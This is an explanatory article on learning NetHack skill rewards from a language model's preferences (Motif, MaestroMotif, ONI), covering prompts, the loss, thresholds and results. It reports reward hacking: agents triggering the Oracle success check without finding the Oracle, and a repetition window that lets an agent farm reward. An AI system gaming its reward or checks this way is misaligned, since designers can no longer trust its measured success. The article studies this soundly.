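# Learning reward functions for skills from a language model's preferences

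## What problem does this method solve, and what is needed to follow it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a function computes at each step, and somebody has to supply that function. A reward function is very hard to write for many behaviours that a person can describe in one sentence.

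One way around the difficulty is to use a large language model as the judge. A person describes the behaviour in a sentence or two. The language model reads short texts about two recorded moments and picks the moment that better fits the description. A small neural network, the reward model, is trained on many of these choices and can then score any moment on its own. An agent learns the behaviour by maximising that score. A skill is a behaviour learned in this way that a larger system can switch on and off.

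Three papers developed the approach, all on the computer game NetHack. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained a single reward for playing the game well. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used a separate description for each of five skills and trained a reward for each. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that collects the language model's answers while the agent trains, so it doesn't need a stock of recorded games. Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang co-wrote all three papers, so the core evidence comes from one circle of researchers and one game.

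### Acting for reward

At every step the agent receives an observation: whatever the environment shows of the current situation, such as a screen, a health counter or a line of text. The agent responds with an action. The environment changes and returns a new observation along with a reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode runs from a fresh start to some ending, such as death or a time limit, and then the next one begins. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

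$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

A reward scores what an agent has done without showing it what to do, so learning is slow when rewards are rare or delayed. Part of the difficulty is exploration, the problem of finding any reward in the first place. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a locked door. Unlike a person, the agent doesn't know what a key is for and has to discover this by chance. Suppose that opening the door takes five particular actions in a row. NetHack offers 93 actions at each step, so an agent choosing at random would produce that sequence about once in seven billion attempts. Every other attempt earns zero reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

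Another problem is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a reward once the agent does get one. Suppose the agent picks up the key at step 40, opens the door at step 900 and earns one point. Nearly all of the 900 actions were irrelevant, and the learning algorithm can only identify the useful ones by comparing many episodes. Discounting makes this worse, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the point at step 900 is worth about 0.0002 at step 40.

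A reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise is simple to write and states the goal accurately, but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it gives the learning algorithm almost nothing to work with. The usual remedy is to add another reward. The reward that comes with the task is the environment reward (also called extrinsic), and the added one is the intrinsic reward. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

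$$\bar{r} = r + \beta \, r^{\text{int}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts.

Designers can write the intrinsic part of the reward by hand, for instance as the remaining distance to a target, but this requires knowledge of the task and must be redone for each new one. They can also reward the agent for novelty. In Random Network Distillation, a common method of this kind, one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is larger on unfamiliar observations and serves as the bonus. Novelty bonuses need no knowledge of the task, but most of what is new in a large world is useless. Zheng and colleagues note that these bonuses fail in environments too big to explore exhaustively in a reasonable time. In Motif and its successors, the intrinsic reward comes from the language model's preferences instead, and in some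 experiments it is the only reward the agent gets.

### A rule that is easy to state and hard to code

The Merchant is one of the five skills in *MaestroMotif*. Its description specifies players that "negotiate, sell and interact with shopkeepers" and includes a warning not to steal. Someone who has never seen the game can understand this description immediately.

A reward function that penalizes stealing from shops in NetHack has to track debts as well as items, because a player can cheat a shopkeeper without carrying anything out. According to NetHackWiki's *Stealing from shops*, using up a charge of an unpaid item incurs a fee, and so does reading a spellbook that belongs to the shop. NetHackWiki's page on paying adds debts for goods that the player has used or destroyed. A programmer who only subtracted a point whenever the agent left a shop with an unpaid item would miss these debts.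 The programmer can't rely on the shopkeeper to prevent theft either, because blocking the door stops only some kinds. The agent must also get into the shop first, and NetHackWiki lists invisible customers, customers on a steed and customers with a visible pick-axe among those whom shopkeepers turn away.

The positive half of the description is no easier to code. An agent rewarded for every sale could learn to sell the armour it needs to survive, and one rewarded for standing next to a shopkeeper could learn to stand there until it starves. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The designer can fix each loophole, but this requires knowing the rules of the game and having access to its internal state. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, cite the same need for specialised knowledge as the reason that reward design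 is expensive.

Maximising the game's own score does not solve the problem. Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with agents that maximise this score and found that those agents rarely trade with shopkeepers.

### From human judges to language models

Learning a reward from comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) were motivated by robot tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to compute success from the robot's sensors. They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to score behaviour in agreement with the answers, and used those scores as the agent's reward. They asked for comparisons because people were more consistent at comparing clips than at giving them absolute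 scores.

The method needed little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were weaker. With 5,500 human comparisons, some agents matched ordinary training, but the agent playing Q*bert never got past the first level. For the benchmark tasks, the contractors who made the comparisons worked from a description of one or two sentences, which is roughly what the language model gets in Motif and MaestroMotif.

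When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because the agent soon reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on and on. Motif also fixes its reward model before the agent starts to train. It uses recordings by players of varied ability, which should help, but the agent may still reach situations that the recordings do not cover.

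Chatbot developers typically trained on comparisons with tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a language model for part of this work. The model compared two answers to a harmful request and chose the better one according to a written principle from a list of about ten. They mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and used it as the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. The method also put the aim of the training in a short text that anyone could read and change, rather than leaving it implicit in thousands of separate judgments. Bai and colleagues warned, however, that handing supervision to a machine automates decisions further and may obscure them. Anthropic, where they worked, later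 used the technique for its Claude models, according to *Claude's Constitution*.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, carried the idea over to agents that act. A survey, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), credits them with the first study to use a large language model for an agent's reward, although earlier researchers had trained smaller models to match actions to instructions. Kwon's group gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective, a text record of what the agent had done and a question: did this satisfy the objective? "Yes" became a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. They tried this on three tasks:

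| Task | GPT-3's labels correct | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 reward | Agent's accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game (accept or reject a split of money) | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player matrix games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation over books, hats and balls | 90% | 80% | 84% |

The figure for matrix games is low partly because an answer with one wrong outcome was marked entirely wrong. But accuracy also fell for most objectives when the researchers shuffled the payoffs, and they suspected that these famous games were in GPT-3's training text. The same concern applies to NetHack. In a pilot, ten people chose a negotiating style and supplied three examples. On average, they rated the agent trained for their style 3.7 out of 5, and an agent trained for the opposite style 1.6.

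These tasks were small. A negotiation lasted at most 100 steps, and a yes or no at the end was enough. That signal would be a poor guide for an agent that needs to know whether it is making progress thousands of steps before any success. NetHack agents also train on a billion steps or more, and Zheng and colleagues consider it infeasible to query a language model about every observation on that scale. Motif instead asks about a sample of pairs and has a small network generalise from the answers. Other researchers, including Xie and colleagues, had language models write the reward as program code. Reward design with language models is still an active field, with papers such as *MLREF* (2026).

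### The premise

Motif is based on the idea that judging is often easier than doing. Christiano and colleagues had relied on the same idea with people, who can recognise a good backflip by a robot without being able to steer the robot through one. Mila's *Motif*, a plain-language account from the Montreal institute where several of the authors worked, points out that a language model's knowledge is abstract while an agent has to choose fine-grained actions. Playing NetHack directly would require the model to read a map of symbols and select the right command thousands of times, whereas comparing two events requires only general knowledge, such as that killing a monster is better than starving.

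This premise is plausible, but it could fail in several ways. A judge that sees only a line of text cannot account for a theft that the line leaves out. Single moments can also mislead, since picking up gold looks like progress even when something deadly is standing behind the agent. It would be more worrying if the judge were right about nearly all ordinary moments but wrong about a few strange ones, because an agent that maximises the learned reward will drift towards the highest-scoring moments, even if their scores are wrong. Only experiments can show whether judging is sufficiently easier for the method to work.

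### NetHack and its messages

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game from 1987, drawn in text characters. The player must descend through more than 50 levels to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, then escape with it and offer it to a god. The game generates most of the dungeon afresh each time, so memorising a route doesn't help. When the character dies, the player has to start a new game from the top of the dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research platform that agents can play at high speed. The platform gives the agent a grid of symbols for the visible part of the level, the character's statistics, the inventory and the current message. Of the 93 actions, 16 are movements and the rest are commands such as eating, kicking and praying.

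Successful games last tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which introduced a large collection of recorded games, reports that episodes are ten to a hundred times the length of those in StarCraft II. Agents that learn from scratch do badly under these conditions. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, attributes this to rare rewards, difficult credit assignment, and the length and randomness of the game.

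Researchers mostly measure progress by the in-game score, which rises with depth, kills and gold. Küttler and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since experts can win the game while keeping their score low. Other tasks reward the agent only once. In Klissarov and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a certain level, or for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and earns nothing before that.

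The most important feature of the game for this method is the line of text at the top of the screen. On about 10 to 20% of screens, the game prints a message there about what has just happened, such as a monster dying, the character starving or a wall blocking the way. Küttler and colleagues quote one sequence in which a figurine comes to life, blinds and kills the hero, and a medallion then brings the hero back, all within a dozen short sentences. The messages serve as captions that a language model can compare without seeing the map.

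NetHack is a favourable place to try this idea because its messages describe events in English, and a language model could have learned what they mean from text such as the game's thorough fan-written encyclopedia. Few environments have such messages, and few have an encyclopedia as thorough.

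## How does a sentence about a skill become a reward function?

In Motif and MaestroMotif, the language model that compares moments (the annotator) makes all its comparisons before the agent starts to train.

### Collecting moments to compare

The method starts with a large set of observations, with no record of the player's actions or rewards. Klissarov and colleagues chose this format for Motif because such data is easier to obtain. For example, a video of someone playing shows the screen but not which keys they pressed. The players don't have to be good, as long as their games cover enough different situations.

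To collect games for Motif, the researchers trained a standard NetHack agent on the game score for a billion steps, recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, and repeated the run ten times from different random starts. This produced about 10,000 games, some played by near-beginners and some by the best agents the standard method produced. From the roughly 10 million observations in these games, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs at random. They used the same pairs for every description they tried, so only the labels changed.

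Zheng and colleagues object that this step assumes part of what the method is supposed to provide. The recordings contain no rewards, but the agents that produced them had learned from the game score. In an environment without such a score, it is unclear how to get varied recordings. Making the recordings also takes a billion steps of play before the real training begins. For MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues combined games by a Motif agent with human games from the *Dungeons and Data* collection, but human games help only where people have already played a lot.

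Fewer pairs would probably have been enough. When Klissarov and colleagues discarded pairs from the highest-scoring games, or from both extremes, Motif's performance hardly fell as long as about 100,000 pairs remained. It collapsed only when a few tens of thousands were left. Using fewer pairs saves a lot of compute. They roughly estimate that labelling 100,000 pairs with the released code and their largest model takes 72 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 2.6 seconds per pair. At that rate the full set takes 360 GPU-hours, and a system with five skills has to label its pairs separately for each skill.

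### Writing the prompt

The skill description is one part of a longer prompt, the text that the language model receives. The rest is a template that stays the same for all five MaestroMotif skills. Its instructions run roughly as follows:

1. You will see two short descriptions of gameplay. First write down what you know about NetHack, including the goal of the game.
2. Analyse what each description means, using only its contents and your knowledge of the game, and compare the two.
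3. Here is the preference to apply: *(the skill description goes here)*.
4. Above all, refuse to anger your god.
5. Finish by naming the description that fits the preference better, 1 or 2. If both contain undesirable events, answer "None".

The two observations follow in a fixed format. In Motif, each observation is just the game's message, which may be blank. In MaestroMotif, the annotator also sees the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how the situation differs from 100 steps earlier.

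The fourth instruction is there because praying too often in NetHack angers a god, which can be fatal. A designer who had never played the game would not think to include it. So although the procedure replaces programming with writing, the writer still benefits from knowing the game.

The five descriptions are short enough to paraphrase almost completely:

| Skill | What the annotator should prefer | What it should reject |
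|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Adventure within one dungeon level, such as fighting monsters or finding gold and scrolls | Dropping those finds; going up or down a level |
| Descender | Exploring by going down, as a matter of urgency | Staying on the same level or, worse, going up |
| Ascender | Successfully going up a level, which is the only thing that counts as progress | Staying on the same level, "no matter the consequences" |
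| Merchant | Negotiating with shopkeepers, selling to them and dealing with them in other ways | Stealing from shops |
| Worshipper | Using an altar, mainly to find out whether items are cursed or blessed | Using it mainly to pray or to please a god |

None of these descriptions explains how to carry out the skill. The Descender's doesn't mention looking for a staircase, and the Merchant's doesn't mention finding a shop. The agent has to discover these steps by trial and error.

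The wording also leaves out things that Klissarov and colleagues presumably wanted. Elsewhere in the paper, they summarise the Discoverer's job as exploring, collecting items and surviving any encounters, but the description in the prompt includes fighting and omits survival. The annotator may still favour survival as part of good play in general. The Ascender's description, however, encourages it to disregard survival, since "no matter the consequences" covers dying.

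At the end of Motif's template, the annotator is asked which description is more likely to make progress towards the goal. This fits Motif's default description, which tells the annotator to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down. It would work badly for the Ascender, because a player makes progress in NetHack mostly by going down. MaestroMotif's last instruction therefore refers to the stated preference instead. The annotator still begins by recalling the goal of the game, so it probably still favours ordinary good play to some extent.

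Motif also uses a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt tells the model to act as a "helpful and honest judge" of NetHack play and not to share false information. Klissarov and colleagues found that this wording helped the model focus on the messages it was given. With some other prompts, it described events that had not happened.

### Getting an answer

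Motif used Meta's openly available Llama 2 as its annotator, in the version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). MaestroMotif used the later Llama 3.1 at the same size. Before relying on Llama 2, the researchers asked it about NetHack, and it described the game and its goal accurately. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. A model like that could still produce labels, but they would not be based on knowledge of the game.

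A larger annotator isn't always better. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on two tasks, although size had mattered with the older Llama 2.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods for learning skills, expresses the annotator as a function

$$\text{LLM}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{G} \to \{1, 2, \varnothing\},$$

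which takes two states and a goal in natural language and returns "first", "second" or "none". The goal is an input like the other two. A designer who wants a different skill can therefore keep the recordings and change the sentence.

The annotator, Llama 2, is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Klissarov and colleagues print two of its answers in full. In the first, it chose the message "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm" over "It's solid stone", reasoning that a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and a helmet could help in a fight, while the stone offered nothing. The researchers present this as an example of foresight, because the answer takes into account where the staircase might lead.

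This example also shows a mistake. The message refers to a staircase that leads up, so the model chose a sensible label partly for the wrong reason. The mistake did no harm here because the helmet was worth having anyway, but the same mistake in labels for a Descender would teach the agent to value the wrong stairs.

In the second example, the model compared a blank message with "It's solid stone" and answered "None". It mistook the stone for the floor under the player, when the game actually prints this message if the player bumps into a wall, but the label was still reasonable. The model added that it could judge better if it knew the player's surroundings, inventory and current level. MaestroMotif later supplied the current level, among other information.

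A program extracts only the label from the model's reply. It searches for the phrase "best_description" followed by 1, 2 or "none", allowing for some variation in format. If it finds no match, it asks the model again which one is best and repeats the required format. If the second reply has no match either, the researchers discard the pair. They obtained a label for around 90% of pairs with Llama 2 and around 98% with Llama 3.1. At 90%, Motif would lose about 50,000 of its 500,000 pairs. This matters little if the failures are random, but if the model fails more often on confusing messages, the reward model will have fewer labels to learn from for the moments that are hardest to judge.

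When the two messages in a pair are identical, often because both are blank, the program records "none" without consulting the annotator. This happens in 5 to 10% of pairs, which is surprisingly low because NetHack prints a message on only 10 to 20% of screens. If the researchers had drawn pairs evenly from all screens, at least 64% would have been two blanks. A rate of 10% or less means that blanks made up no more than about a third of the sample. The sampled moments are therefore much more eventful than ordinary play, which affects how to interpret the thresholds described below.

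### From labels to scores

The reward model has to generalise from these labels to every moment the agent encounters. In Motif, it reads the message character by character and outputs one number. Because it works on spelling, it can give "You kill the gecko!" a sensible score after learning from labels about newts. In MaestroMotif, it also receives the comparison with 100 steps earlier.

Nobody tells the network what the numbers should be. It has to find scores that would explain the annotator's choices, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between the two. If the network scores observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ as $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is

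$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same formula for human judgments, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the labels that the annotator actually gave as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces the loss

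$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,t \log P + (1 - t)\log(1 - P)\,\big],$$

where $t$ is 1 if the label is "first", 0 if it is "second" and ½ if it is "none". Klissarov and colleagues express the last case as the logarithm of $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which amounts to the same thing.

Take two messages that occur in the game, with invented scores. Suppose the network currently gives "The door opens" a score of 1.2 and "It's solid stone" a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the door is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$. The loss depends on the label that the annotator gave:

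| Label | Loss | Slope of the loss as the gap grows | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the door) | 0.31 | −0.27 | Widens the gap a little |
| Second (the stone) | 1.31 | +0.73 | Narrows the gap strongly |
| None | 0.81 | +0.23 | Narrows the gap a little |

The slope of the loss is $P - t$, the difference between the prediction and the label, so a label changes the network more when it is further from the prediction. For the label "none", the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal.

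If the annotator preferred the door in 73% of many such comparisons, training would settle at a gap of 1.0. The gap would be 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The scores therefore reflect how reliably the annotator prefers one kind of moment to another, not how much better it is. For example, the annotator would nearly always prefer finding gold to a wall, whether it was three pieces or three hundred. The network can learn that three hundred is better only from pairs that compare different amounts of gold, or gold with something else of intermediate value.

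Real labels are also more uniform than this calculation suggests. Motif samples the model's replies with very little randomness, so the same pair would get the same answer almost every time, and no finite gap between the two scores would then be large enough. In practice, the scores stay moderate because the network has to fit many pairs at once and trains only briefly. Motif's reward model makes 10 passes through the data, by which point its loss on a held-out fifth of the pairs has stopped improving. MaestroMotif's makes 20.

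The language model answers "none" both when two moments are equally good and when it can't compare them, and the loss always treats that answer as a tie. Christiano and colleagues let people give these as separate answers, and they treated only the first as a tie and discarded the second. In MaestroMotif's template, "None" is also the answer when both moments contain undesirable events. If a player steals from a shop in one moment and angers a god in the other, the label moves the two scores closer together but doesn't push both down. The network can learn that both events are bad only from other pairs, in which they lose to something harmless.

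Christiano's group also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so that an occasional slip could not distort the scores too much. Motif's loss makes no such allowance. If the network scores the right answer 5 points above the other, a single wrong label adds 5.0 to the loss under Motif's formula, but would add about 2.9 with the allowance. Motif instead protects against bad labels with the "none" option, which lets an uncertain annotator decline to choose, and a threshold on the finished scores.

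### From scores to rewards

A comparison can show that one moment is better than another, but not that either is good. If the network added 100 to all its scores, every gap between scores would stay the same, and so would every predicted probability and the loss. The labels therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, so a raw score of 1.2 could belong to a good moment or a bad one.

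The constant matters a great deal because the agent adds up its rewards over thousands of steps. If every step added an extra 0.5, then with a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive would be worth up to 50, as much as opening about forty doors at 1.2 each. If every step subtracted 0.5 instead, the agent would have a reason to die quickly. The annotator's answers don't determine the constant, so someone has to choose it.

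Motif and MaestroMotif settle it with two operations. As Zheng and colleagues spell out for Motif, the researchers first subtract the average score over the labelled dataset, $\mu$, and divide by the standard deviation, $\sigma$. They then set every value below a threshold $\epsilon$ to zero. With a third operation that reduces the reward for repetition, the complete formula is

$$z = \frac{r_\phi(o) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r^{\text{int}}(o) = \begin{cases} z / N(o)^3 & \text{if } z \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

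where $r_\phi(o)$ is the reward model's score for observation $o$, and $N(o)$ is the number of times that the observation has occurred, including this time.

The threshold is a percentile of the scores. Motif uses the 50th, so the better half of recorded moments earn something. MaestroMotif uses the 85th percentile for four of its skills and the 95th for the Discoverer. To see the effect on the example, assume that 1.2 and 0.2 are the values after normalisation and that the scores follow a bell curve:

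| Threshold | Value needed | Reward for "The door opens" | Reward for "It's solid stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile (Motif) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 85th percentile (four MaestroMotif skills) | 1.04 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 95th percentile (Discoverer) | 1.64 | 0 | 0 |

The same two scores produce three different rewards. With the loosest threshold, the agent is rewarded a little for walking into rock, and with the strictest, it gets no reward for opening a door. Whoever picks the percentile therefore decides which moments are worth pursuing, although the annotator's labels determine how those moments are ranked.

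Klissarov and colleagues introduced the threshold to reduce noise from an imperfect annotator. It also keeps a constant offset in the learned reward from affecting the agent, because every dull moment now gets a reward of exactly zero and the agent neither gains nor loses reward just by staying alive. The drawback is that the agent is penalized no more for a forbidden event than for a dull one.

The exact percentile probably matters more for some skills than for others. On the game-score task, Motif's results changed little over a wide range of thresholds. Many different events raise the score, so an agent can still do well if some irrelevant events are rewarded. A narrow skill is more sensitive to the threshold. If shopkeepers featured in only 1% of the recorded moments, a threshold at the 85th percentile would still reward 15% of all moments, most of them unrelated to trade. The code that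 Klissarov and colleagues released for MaestroMotif includes a separate file of recorded moments for each skill, and the relevant share may be higher in those files. But the percentile is always computed from recordings, and an agent in training will meet a different mix of events.

### Discounting repetition

The reward model scores each observation independently, so the tenth opening of the same door gets the same score as the first. Dividing by $N^3$ corrects for this. If "The door opens" gets a reward of 1.2 the first time, it gets $1.2/8 = 0.15$ the second time and $1.2/27 = 0.044$ the third. Without the count, Motif's agents got stuck in endless loops.

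In Motif the count runs over the whole episode, which puts a ceiling on what any one message can earn. The papers don't need to state this ceiling, since it follows from the formula. The sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{27} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots$$

never exceeds about 1.2, however many terms it has. An agent that opens and closes a door for an entire episode therefore collects at most 1.2 times its first reward, or 1.44 in the example, and gets more than four fifths of that from the first opening. With an exponent of 1 instead of 3 the sum would grow without limit. The ceiling applies to each wording separately, so killing a newt and killing a gecko both pay in full.

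MaestroMotif counts messages only over the last 20 steps. Klissarov and colleagues explain that counting over whole episodes is difficult in many environments, while a short memory is easy to keep. The shorter window also suits skills, because an agent may need the same skill many times in one game. Under Motif's count, which covers the whole episode, a fifth descent with the same message would earn 1/125 of the reward for the first, so further descents would add little to the Descender's reward.

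The shorter window, however, removes the ceiling on total reward. If the same observation occurs at every step, the count stays at 20 and each occurrence earns $1.2/8000$, or 0.00015. But an agent that waits until the previous occurrence has left the window receives the full 1.2 again. In 1,000 steps it could do this 50 times and collect 60, compared with at most 1.44 under Motif's rule. The agent can therefore keep earning reward indefinitely from any rewarding event that it can trigger at will, at intervals of 20 steps or more.

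### Training the policy

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the finished reward function to train a policy. Motif and MaestroMotif both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which plays many games in parallel, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how much each update changes the policy.

In Motif, the annotator and reward model receive only the message, while the policy also receives the map and the character's statistics. The agent can therefore learn from the map how to reach a door, even though its reward depends only on the text that appears when the door opens.

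Motif combines this reward with the environment reward, giving both a weight of 0.1 for the game-score task. For tasks with a single rare reward, it raises the environment reward's weight to 10. MaestroMotif sets that weight to zero, so it trains the skills only on the annotator's preferences.

This last stage takes less than a tenth of the estimated GPU time for labelling all 500,000 pairs. Klissarov and colleagues report about 20,000 steps per second on one GPU and 20 CPU cores, so the two billion steps in their released training command take about 28 hours. However, the labelling happens only once per description, and the same reward model can then train any number of agents.

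## Can such a reward train a capable agent by itself?

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on five NetHack tasks: maximizing the game score, three staircase tasks and finding the Oracle. They trained some agents on the intrinsic reward alone and others on the intrinsic and environment rewards combined. The main baselines used the environment reward, either alone or with the novelty bonus from Random Network Distillation (RND). Each result is an average over 10 training runs from different random starts.

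On three of the tasks, the researchers also tried two newer novelty methods. NovelD builds on RND and counts how often the agent has seen an observation in the current episode. E3B learns which features of an observation are related to the agent's actions and rewards unusual values of those features. The researchers tried six bonus sizes for each novelty method to make the comparison fair.

A staircase task normally ends when the agent reaches the target level. An agent that gets only intrinsic reward would lose all its future reward at that moment, so it could learn to avoid the stairs. Klissarov and colleagues therefore let episodes continue until the character died in the runs that used only intrinsic reward.

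| Task | Environment reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Points throughout the game | Motif's reward alone beat training on the score, and the combination did best |
| Staircase | 50 for reaching level 2 | Motif learned faster, but RND ended higher |
| Staircase (levels 3 and 4) | 50 for reaching the level | Motif's reward alone made significant progress, and the combination made more |
| Oracle | 50 for finding the Oracle | The combination succeeded about 30% of the time, and no competitor made meaningful progress |

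Most surprisingly, agents that were never rewarded for scoring ended with higher scores than agents trained to maximise the score. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which an intrinsic reward alone had beaten the environment reward on a complex task with frequent rewards. None of the novelty methods improved significantly on the score reward. The abstract of their 2024 ICLR paper makes the same claims as the 2023 preprint, word for word.

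In the main staircase experiments, the environment reward alone and RND both had a success rate of zero on levels 3 and 4. But according to the paper's appendix, some of the competing methods made gains on level 4 when they also received the environment reward, so Motif was not the only method to make progress there. Zheng and colleagues later confirmed in their own runs that the environment reward alone failed completely on both levels.

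The Oracle result needs a larger correction. D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that the agents mostly set off the success check without going to the Oracle. When the researchers fixed the check, agents with the combined reward still found the Oracle, but less often. Agents with only the intrinsic reward did slightly better than the competitors.

These agents are capable only by comparison with other agents that learn NetHack from scratch. The hardest staircase task ends on the fourth of more than 50 levels, and Zheng and colleagues place all of these tasks in the very earliest part of the game. Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents that had played the recorded games, but those earlier agents were weak players.

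There is also some evidence from outside NetHack. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) trained agents on rewards learned from a language model's preferences in NetHack, the word game Wordle, a set of web-page tasks and a simulated robot arm. The agents had no access to the environment reward and averaged 89.9 on a common scale, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on rewards that people had designed. The researchers don't conclude that learned rewards are better, since an expert could always add more knowledge to a hand-written reward. For the robot arm, they first had to give the language model extra training.

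### Why training on the score gave a lower score

Training an agent to maximise the score may not produce the highest score. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps from whatever the agent already does, so it tends to find behaviour that earns points quickly. In NetHack, an agent can do this by going down, because each new level gives a reward and often has gold. But each new level also has more dangerous monsters, and Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score rushed down before they were strong enough to survive.

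Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on the combined reward died somewhat sooner but went deeper, where their better fighting skills earned them more gold and a higher score.

The score-trained agents were just as short-sighted with their pets. Each character starts with a pet that helps in fights. Killing it earns points immediately and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. The score-trained agents killed their pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on Motif's reward did so in 33.4%, although this figure varied a lot between runs.

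The researchers also varied the weight of the score in the combined reward. Agents did best when the score and the intrinsic reward had about equal weight. As the score's weight increased further, performance fell towards that of agents trained on the score alone, as one would expect if the learned reward was responsible for the advantage.

However, Motif's default description gives the annotator the main ways to earn points. Klissarov and colleagues therefore removed it, leaving the model with only its prior knowledge of NetHack. Agents trained on the resulting reward alone still performed well, so the model could infer a sensible goal without the description. Restoring the one-sentence description improved the agents' scores significantly.

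The count that reduces the reward for repeated messages cannot explain Motif's results on the Oracle task. It was a possible explanation because counting itself encourages exploration, and the score-trained agents had no such term. To test it, the researchers gave every message a value of 1 and left out the language model. If they kept the count, as they presumably did, the agent earned reward just for seeing messages that were new in the current episode. This reward led to no meaningful progress on the task.

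The count does seem necessary, though. Zheng and colleagues built a much simpler reward that measures how similar the words in a message are to the words in the goal description. This reward performed close to Motif with the count, but without the count its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tried.

Because the count is added by hand, an agent that relies on it is not trained by the learned reward alone. In the later experiments on four environments, Klissarov and colleagues tried to get the same effect on NetHack through the prompt. They showed the annotator two short sequences of observations instead of two single moments and told it to avoid repetitive ones. Agents did about as well as with the count, but only when the annotator kept labelling new experience during training and the reward model's input included some history. Performance collapsed when the labels came from a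 fixed set of recordings, as they do in Motif.

### Rewards that anticipate progress

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Motif works partly because the annotator favours events that usually lead to something good. The messages with the highest learned reward include "The door opens." and messages about finding a hidden passage or moving a boulder out of the way. None of these events is an achievement in itself, but there may be something useful behind a door, and the language model has presumably learned this from text. Even when the prompt asked only for gold, messages about trying to open doors rose in the ranking.

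The researchers call this an anticipatory reward and compare it to a value function. A value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows from state $s$. Suppose that a goal worth 1 point lies 20 steps beyond a door. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the open door has a value of $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$ for an agent that walks straight to the goal. For a beginner that gets there only one time in ten, the value is about 0.08 or less. The environment reward for opening the door is zero in both cases.

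If the reward function already gives the agent a reward for the door, the agent gets useful feedback much sooner, which Klissarov and colleagues think makes credit assignment much easier.

The 2024 experiments by Klissarov and colleagues tested this idea more directly in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. The reward learned from the model's preferences also marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. An agent trained on this learned reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the time needed with the environment reward.

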